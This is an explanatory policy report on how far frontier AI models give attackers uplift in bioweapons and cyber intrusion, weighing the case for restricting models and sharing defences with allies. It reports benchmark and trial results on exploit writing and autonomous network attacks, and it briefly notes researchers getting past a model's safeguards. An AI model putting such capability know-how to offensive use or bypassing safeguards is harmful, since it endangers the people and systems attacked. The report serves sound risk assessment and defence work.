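# AI misuse in biology and cyberattacks as a reason to restrict models and share defences with allies

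## What is the argument for restricting powerful models while sharing cyber defences?

Advanced AI models can find security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. They may also help people make biological weapons. The US government and the companies that build the strongest models cite these dangers as their reason for restricting access to the models. Since April 2026, they have also given selected defenders of computer systems access to abilities that the public does not get. The first recipients were mainly large American firms, followed by public bodies in Europe and NATO. The argument for both restricting and sharing is that attackers will probably get these abilities eventually, so defenders should get them first and use the time to fix the flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.

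### Basic terms

Knowledge or a tool is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. With AI models, both uses may even involve the same request. Someone who asks a model to look for flaws in code may want to fix the code or to break into a company that runs it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave a biological example when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company had tested how well its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this kind of virus as a carrier, so better predictions could speed up medicine, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's strongest models beat specialised protein models at the task without any specific training for it.

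Uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person over what they could do with other available means. For example, a cook who reads out a recipe over the phone gives no uplift to someone who owns the cookbook, but could give a good deal by explaining why their sauce has split. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could identify the same flaws. If so, the bypass would have given an attacker almost no uplift.

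A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. What a model can do is stored in its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts, and a developer can keep these private or release them. With hosted access, the weights stay on the company's computers and users send in requests. The company can monitor the requests, refuse some and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a downloader can remove the safeguards through further training. The restrictions discussed here therefore work only while the weights stay private.

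A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is a method of using that flaw, and a patch is a fix for it. Because software exists in many identical copies, one exploit works on every copy until its owner installs the patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack. The flaw, which now has a patch, let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash that machine.

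### The five premises

The argument needs five claims:

1. Models give harmful users real uplift.
2. Developers and governments can limit access well enough, and for long enough.
3. Defenders can turn earlier access into lasting protection.
4. The security of allies affects one's own, and one can trust those allies with the tools.
5. The gains exceed the costs to the people whom the restrictions shut out.

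Without the claim about lasting protection, the other claims would support at most a plain restriction. The claim about allies extends the case for sharing to other countries. The answer on each of the five claims may differ between biology and computing, so a good case for restricting abilities in one field does not automatically apply to the other.

Anthropic argued in April 2026 that few people used to have the expertise to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and that frontier models had reduced the cost, effort and skill required. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. These findings show what the model can do, but how much it helps depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency with its own experts gains less than a criminal gang with none. Cyberattackers can also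 test an exploit immediately and try again. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so good advice may help less, though the worst outcome would be far worse. Anthropic has nonetheless widened its biological safeguards, saying that models have become better at real scientific tasks and that well-resourced groups might seek their help.

Limits on access can fail if a user finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a hosted model that gets past its safeguards, or if someone else builds an equally capable model without limits. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by about eight months on past trends. They add that rivals may copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. China may not need to copy one, because most assessments hold that it already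 has similar cyber abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. So the premise can only be that restrictions delay access to these abilities. Whether the delay is "long enough" depends on the task, since eight months is plenty of time to repair a web browser but little time to develop a vaccine.

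The claim about lasting protection is where that delay has to pay off. Suppose defenders get an ability at time D and attackers get it at time A. The defensive head start is A − D, and it protects a given system only if

time to find the flaws + time to write patches + time to install them < A − D.

AI has shortened the first term most. By June 2026 the first organisations with Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The other two terms shrink more slowly, as Ee and Kraprayoon point out. A careless patch can stop a working system, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports around the world in 2024. Hospitals and water utilities are slower still because they are short of staff and depend on old equipment. But an installed patch keeps protecting a system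 after attackers catch up, at least until new software brings new flaws. Protection against a new disease can't be sent out overnight as a software patch can, because people have to manufacture and deliver vaccines, drugs, masks and detectors.

Ee and Kraprayoon argue for sharing defences with other countries because much of the infrastructure on which the global internet depends lies outside the United States. A break-in at a foreign supplier can reach its American customers. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, add a strategic reason. Anthropic warned that AI-assisted attacks could strengthen adversaries of "the United States and its allies", and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* also treats the threat as common to both. Sharing requires trusting allies with the tools, since each new recipient is another place from which access could leak. Sharing widely therefore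 shortens the head start that justifies it. Allies also have to place some trust in the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, that Washington was deciding which NATO members could use the most cyber-capable models.

Defences are easier to share safely in biology than in computing. A country can give its neighbours vaccines and disease detectors without giving them the means to design a virus, but anyone given a model that finds vulnerabilities for defence can also use it to find them for an attack.

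The last premise is about how these gains compare with what other people lose. Ee and Kraprayoon, who favour managed access, list several drawbacks: useful inventions arrive later, outsiders cannot easily check a developer's claims about a model they are not allowed to use, and there is a sharp divide between those who have the technology and those who do not. In computing, those without it include defenders. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, noted in June that Britain and the European Union had obtained or been offered early access while most other countries had none. In biology, the restrictions mainly hinder research. At its launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, regardless of who sent them.

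The more a model can do for attackers, the more there is to gain from restricting access to it, but also the more defenders stand to lose if they are shut out. Proof that a model greatly helps attackers would therefore not settle whether the benefit of restricting it outweighs the harm to defenders.

### Where the idea comes from

The general principle is "differential technological development", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed in *Existential Risks*. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be fully effective. But he argued that people could still influence how fast technologies arrived and in what order. They should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral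 drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Dual-use technology fits this scheme badly, as Bostrom recognised. In his account, a technology that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security unless responsible countries develop it, in which case it helps them stay ahead of their enemies. A model that finds vulnerabilities is close to a pure example of such a technology. Much of the present case for sharing with allies depends on this exception, and therefore on a judgement about which countries are responsible.

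OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to apply such caution to a language model. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights), because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model. The company hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions with time to study the effects of each. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that the first version was 8% of the full size and the next about a quarter. OpenAI gave selected partners larger versions to study.

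OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights that November. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such models anyway. The outcome is equally consistent with needless caution and with a model too weak to be worth misusing. The GPT-2 release also provides little evidence on whether giving defenders a head start works, because OpenAI's partners had nothing to patch. They could study machine-written propaganda and try to detect it, while the early users of Mythos Preview could fix the flaws that an attacker would need. Dario Amodei, who co-signed the 2019 announcement, was running Anthropic when it withheld Mythos Preview seven years later.

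In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, moved the argument from delay to repair in its report *Asymmetry by Design*. Bostrom had asked which technologies should come first, while the institute's proposal, "differential access", concerns who should get the same technology first. Developers would promote low-risk cyber abilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny the riskiest by default to everyone except a few defenders. The institute also proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which looks after widely used free software. Eleven months later all three were partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, the institute's researchers Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call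 the companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and want the US government to take the lead.

### Timeline of 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations, and withholds it from the public.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to the most cyber-capable models.
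- 2 June: Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and the same model with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to selected partners.
- 12 June: The US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- 26 June: The US government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Anthropic.
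- 30 June: The government lifts the export controls, and Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day.
- 10 September: The EU's cybersecurity agency is testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).
- 6 October: Anthropic opens three tiers of cyber access to qualifying security professionals.
- 17 November: OpenAI describes its work on NATO's network defences, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026).

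## How much do AI models help someone make a biological weapon?

The case for restricting models begins with the claim that they actually help people who want to cause harm. In biology, the evidence is much stronger for knowledge and planning than for laboratory work. Frontier models answer hard virology questions better than most virologists, and they help biologists write better plans. But in the largest public laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the work than novices with only the internet. Models have improved since then. Anthropic and OpenAI now treat their strongest models as able to help people with little training make known biological weapons, although neither has proved that they can.

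### The stages of an attack

A biological attack has four broad stages: planning it, acquiring what it needs, producing the weapon and delivering it. An attacker has to get through all of them. The overall chance of success is therefore the product of the chances at each stage, where each chance assumes that the earlier stages went well. Take an imaginary group with chances of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1:

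0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

If a model raises the group's chance of success at the second stage from 0.2 to 0.6, the total chance triples to 0.015. If the group has no way to deliver the weapon, its chance at the last stage is zero, and so is the total, however good the model's advice on everything else. A model that gave modest help throughout, making every stage 1.5 times as likely to succeed, would still raise the total about fivefold.

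It is hard to estimate the overall danger from a study of one stage. If attackers already succeed at that stage nine times in ten, even an excellent model can improve their chances only slightly. The danger also depends on the number of attempts, which a model could increase by making the project look feasible to people who would otherwise have given up.

### Laboratory skill

Much of the dispute is about the production stage. Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy and how to handle them without contaminating them. If people can learn these skills only by working beside a mentor for years, a novice's chance of producing a weapon stays near zero even with a better chat model.

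Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people take too much comfort from this. They work at SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, and their team has about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They point out that "tacit knowledge" can mean any know-how an experiment requires, and that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. Ordinary university courses teach such skills.

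### Chat models and biological design tools

Chat models such as Claude and ChatGPT are general systems that answer questions, write code and operate other software. Biological design tools are specialised models, trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, that predict what a molecule will do or propose new ones. One such tool, Evo 2, is open-weight, according to the trade news site Forkast. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese article from September 2026, mentions that a drug-discovery system run in reverse can generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. To turn any of these into a weapon, someone would still have to make the molecules and find out which ones work.

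Chat models mostly help people with little training do what experts already know how to do, while design tools mostly help experts do something new. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research institute GovAI, describes how this division is breaking down. Coding agents, which are chat models that carry out long tasks on a computer, can run design tools for people who could not run them alone. They also let experts generate and test far more designs. GovAI adds that agents could help people remove a design tool's safeguards. Restricting a hosted chat model can therefore limit what people do with an open-weight design tool, even though nobody can recall the tool itself.

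### What written tests show

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025. Its 322 questions are about problems in laboratory experiments, and some include images. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation organisation METR (2026). GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 56%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from the same month, reports a score of 58% on a slightly updated version of the test.

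OpenAI uses the virology questions and three other tests to judge whether a model could help a novice in the laboratory. It bases each threshold on how well experts did.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
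| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model may know an answer and withhold it, so the last column is an upper bound. Counted this way, Astra passes three of the four thresholds. But it passes the tacit-knowledge test only because it refused many questions, so the result is weak evidence of what the model knows. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of tacit knowledge, because they can show that a model recognises the right written answer but not that someone reading it could then do the work by hand.

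High scores on these tests are weak evidence that a model is dangerous. But as METR explains, companies could once help rule out serious risk by showing that their models did worse than experts. That no longer works, and scores rise with each new model. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model scored higher on three of the four knowledge tests than every model SecureBio had tested before.

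People using a model can also score lower than the model does alone. The study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested this on eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer. The participants were 10 people with no scientific background and 47 with some science and programming but no expertise in biology. Those with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. They still did worse than the models did alone, so they did not get the full benefit of the models' ability.

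### What planning studies show

In a 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, 36 people, including experts, students and novices, played attackers planning a biological attack. Some used the internet and one of two language models, and others used the internet alone. Plans made with one model were slightly worse than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with the other were slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used the public versions of the models, which often refused to help. The study is a fair record of what chat models could do at the time, but it is almost no help in judging current models, which are several generations newer.

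In 2024, OpenAI ran its own trial of a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards, using 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. These gains were not statistically significant either.

Company trials of later models found larger effects. In 2025, biologists with doctorates did about twice as well on a written virology task with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Mythos Preview with 33 such biologists, who scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. The difference was significant, but the graders judged no plan fully viable.

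These trials used different tasks, participants and safeguards, so their numbers can't be read as a trend. They do suggest that models once gave little help with planning and now give a good deal, at least to trained biologists. The trials measured how experts rated written plans, which nobody carried out. A better plan raises the overall chance of success only if planning was holding the attacker back.

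### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the physical laboratory work. Their organisation, the American nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

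The participants received goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of the kind that gene therapies use. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

The partial results were more favourable to AI. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data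 are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than doubling the chance of success, but they make a very large effect on a typical task unlikely.

Low success rates weakened the trial. The organisers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference therefore does not rule out an effect from AI.

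The organisers also made some of the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. They provided a fully equipped laboratory, did not require participants to acquire materials, and set separate tasks that nobody had to combine into a whole project. But many participants used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong in a dish of cells. A determined attacker would have more time and a stronger reason to learn.

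The disappointing results have two explanations, with opposite implications for later models. The first is that the work requires tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work. If so, better text would not help them much. The second is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including on which materials to use, and that models from 2026 were more accurate.

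Bad advice probably explains a good part of the result. Novices did best at growing cells, the task that should have depended most on tacit skill, and more than half of them managed it without AI. This fits the view of Jia and colleagues that beginners can learn the basic skills. Assembling DNA was much harder, and there the models often recommended the wrong materials. The trial therefore probably understates how much a 2026 model would help a novice. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the advice, not what people could do with it in a laboratory, so the size of the difference is unknown.

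Results from a laboratory trial will nearly always describe outdated models. This trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and developers released four new frontier models during it. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about every six months to check the results of quicker tests, and warns that this one covered only novices. Studying whether AI can help a team of experts design a new weapon is harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at something new is hard to define.

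### What the developers concluded in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both separate help with known weapons from help with new ones. OpenAI rates a model's biological ability as High if the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and as Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

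Anthropic's lower tier, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Its upper tier, CB-2, covers models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical. It calls the High rating a precaution and says further laboratory studies could change it. For the Critical level, it used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. On the test of predicting how well altered versions of a virus's shell will assemble, Astra scored 0.528, practically the same as the previous model and below the threshold of 0.600. OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary, and it set three of them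 partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

Anthropic has gone further in public. In its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the version without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon, meaning abilities the person could not find anywhere else. It gave this as the reason for blocking almost all biology questions at launch. The post refers to Anthropic's own assessments but does not give their numbers.

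On 1 September Anthropic found that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, still falls short of CB-2. This is consistent with the August statement, since a model can help an attacker a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic states in the summary of the system card that the model has CB-1 ability, but in the detailed discussion it says that it is hard to be fully confident of this and that it treats the model as CB-1 to be cautious.

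The September finding rests mainly on expert judgement. Anthropic asked experts to work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). None of them gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

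A separate exercise suggests that the gap between generalist and specialist biologists is closing. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. These teams did slightly better on average, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise involved only five teams planning a defence on paper, so it gives only a hint of what attackers could do.

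The weaknesses Anthropic lists matter most for novices. Mythos 5.1 made some errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as if they were known figures, and reassured users about obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, while others kept them in their work. The model also kept returning to the same design instead of producing new ideas. Some of these weaknesses may be worse in the version the testers used, which had no safeguards.

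Outsiders can do little to check these judgements. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that companies often define the scope of outside testing themselves, and that nothing obliges them to act on what the testers find. A company could understate a model's risk so that it can release it, or overstate the model's abilities as advertising. Anthropic still restricts its newest model of this kind, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations, citing the model's abilities in biology and computing.

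### Who might use the help

The US intelligence community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, as Anthropic quotes it, warns that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" and says that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This supports the claim that capable and willing attackers exist. Anthropic adds its own claim that frontier models could speed up these programmes.

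States already have laboratories and trained staff, so they would gain little from help aimed at novices. They would gain from a model that could replace rare specialists, but Anthropic and OpenAI think their models still can't do this. A small group without experts has more to gain from existing models, but it could also fail at more stages.

Some worrying use has come from people who already know biology. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic made public in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped develop weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations. The cases are poor evidence that the scientists intended to build weapons, because vaccine research can require the same experiments.

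### The sceptics' case and the reply

MIT Technology Review reports that many scientists think existing safeguards against biological weapons are enough. They have a good case. Nobody has shown that a model took someone from an intention to a working weapon. The tests measure models' answers, and the most realistic trial found no significant effect on finished work. Biological work is also slow however fast the model is, because cells take days to grow and only an experiment can show whether a design works.

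Few groups have tried to carry out a biological attack, and those that did mostly found it hard. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with plenty of money and some trained scientists, failed in its biological attacks in the early 1990s and killed people with a chemical weapon instead. But the sect's failure is also a reason to worry about AI models, because a CB-1 model could help the sort of group that is motivated and has some technical training but gets stuck partway.

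The main reply is that a rare event can matter more than many common ones if it is bad enough. Parry, Williams and colleagues put rough numbers on this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results of the Active Site trial were known, and surveyed 65 of them again afterwards. Beforehand, the median respondent expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish the core tasks, about five times the real figure. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40%.

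Respondents to both surveys also estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered twice, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%, compared with 0.3% before.

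An extra 0.4 percentage points means 400 expected deaths in a single year for an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, the bottom of the range, and 40,000 for one that killed ten million. These figures rest on guesswork. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues found that the range narrowed a good deal once people had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts, which is a reason to run more trials.

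On its own, the reply could justify restricting almost any biological knowledge, because it requires only a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. It needs evidence that a particular model adds to the danger, and it has to account for the medical research that a restriction would delay. For known weapons, the evidence now justifies caution with the strongest models, but it doesn't establish how much danger they add. For new weapons, the developers' own tests still suggest that the models are short of good ideas and sound judgement.

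How long a developer can reasonably wait for better evidence depends on how it releases the model. METR argues that a company can accept a few months of uncertainty about a hosted model if misuse is unlikely, because it can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to happen before release.

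## How much do AI models help attackers break into computers?

The evidence that models help attackers is stronger in computing than in biology. In tests, frontier models find unknown flaws in widely used software, write working exploits for them, and take over small simulated networks without human help. Criminals and spies have also used models in real intrusions, and in some of these the AI carried out most of the intrusion. It is less clear how well models do against strong defences, and how much better the newest models are at finding flaws than earlier ones.

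### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker first chooses and studies a target. They then get in by exploiting a vulnerability, using a stolen password or deceiving an employee. The first computer they reach rarely holds what they want, so they try to gain more control over it and move to others on the same network. Finally they do what they came for, such as copying files or locking them for ransom. They risk setting off an alarm the whole time.

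Models can speed up several of these stages. *AI Cyberattacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes attackers using AI to pick out valuable targets, steal login details and carry out intrusions faster.

As in biology, an attack fails if any necessary stage fails. But a failed attempt costs a computer attacker very little, and they can move on to someone else. If the chance of breaking into any one target is p, and an attacker tries n unrelated targets, the chance of getting into at least one is

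1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attacker with a 1% chance of breaking into each of 200 targets has about an 87% chance of breaking into at least one. A person who needs a week for each target would take almost four years to try them all, while software can work on many at once. So even a mediocre automated attacker is useful to a criminal who doesn't care which company pays. A spy who wants one particular ministry's files gains less from trying many targets and needs more skill.

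The abilities that matter most here are finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it, and running a whole attack. An attacker can sometimes skip finding a flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, point out that much real harm comes from flaws that have a patch some owners have not installed.

### Finding flaws

Carlini and colleagues work at Anthropic and published their tests on the day the company announced Mythos Preview. They gave the model the source code of real programs on isolated machines and asked it to look for vulnerabilities. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

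The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many online services use to process video. People had tested FFmpeg for years by feeding it huge numbers of random files, but neither they nor anyone reading the code had noticed the flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to exploit. They also had professional reviewers check 198 of the model's reports, and the reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

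None of this shows that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than earlier models. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI examined that question in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found the answer unclear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations rose after April, to more than three times the 2025 level in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so some of the rise may have come from the extra searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

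Two other findings support this. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview also found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners on its code. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools.

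Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that its predecessors had been good too. It improved on them more clearly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. It could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Fewer false alarms can matter as much to a software maintainer as finding more flaws, because each false report takes up time.

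### Writing exploits

The improvement was much larger here. Four tests compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about two months earlier.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine | 2 | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of a program, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software | 0 | 10 |
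| ExploitGym: known flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: known flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

Carlini and colleagues reported the first two results. A JavaScript engine is the part of a browser that runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 had made its two exploits in several hundred attempts. The ten takeovers in the second test were of fully patched programs.

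*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models did on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, two tests whose development was led by university researchers. In both tests the model receives a flaw that already has a patch and has to turn it into an exploit. ExploitGym gives it two hours and, in the standard version, switches off some of the usual defences. The test's designers told Epoch AI that probably only 60–70% of the flaws in the set allow a full exploit, so 157 successes amount to about 27% of the achievable total.

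ExploitBench tests AI models on flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. A program checks for 16 abilities that an attacker might gain, the highest of which is running any code they like. This is roughly equivalent to controlling one browser tab, and the attacker would need a further exploit to control the computer. Anthropic ran its own models in this test, but the benchmark's designers verified the results and the transcripts.

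Anthropic's employees did much of the testing, but the results don't rely on the company's claims alone. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploitation, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

Carlini and colleagues also reported failures. Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that someone could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did write exploits that give someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine full control of it. It also found a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

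Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work, which also made it better at fixing flaws. A developer therefore can't easily avoid the danger by leaving hacking out of the training.

AI models that get better at finding vulnerabilities do not always get better at exploiting them. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Such a model would suit a company that wants to help defenders while giving attackers less help.

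### Running a whole attack

An exploit is only one part of an attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, measures both separate skills and complete attacks. It tests separate skills with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

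To test models on complete attacks, AISI builds simulated networks of several computers, called cyber ranges. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

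A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, along with GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10, matching the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

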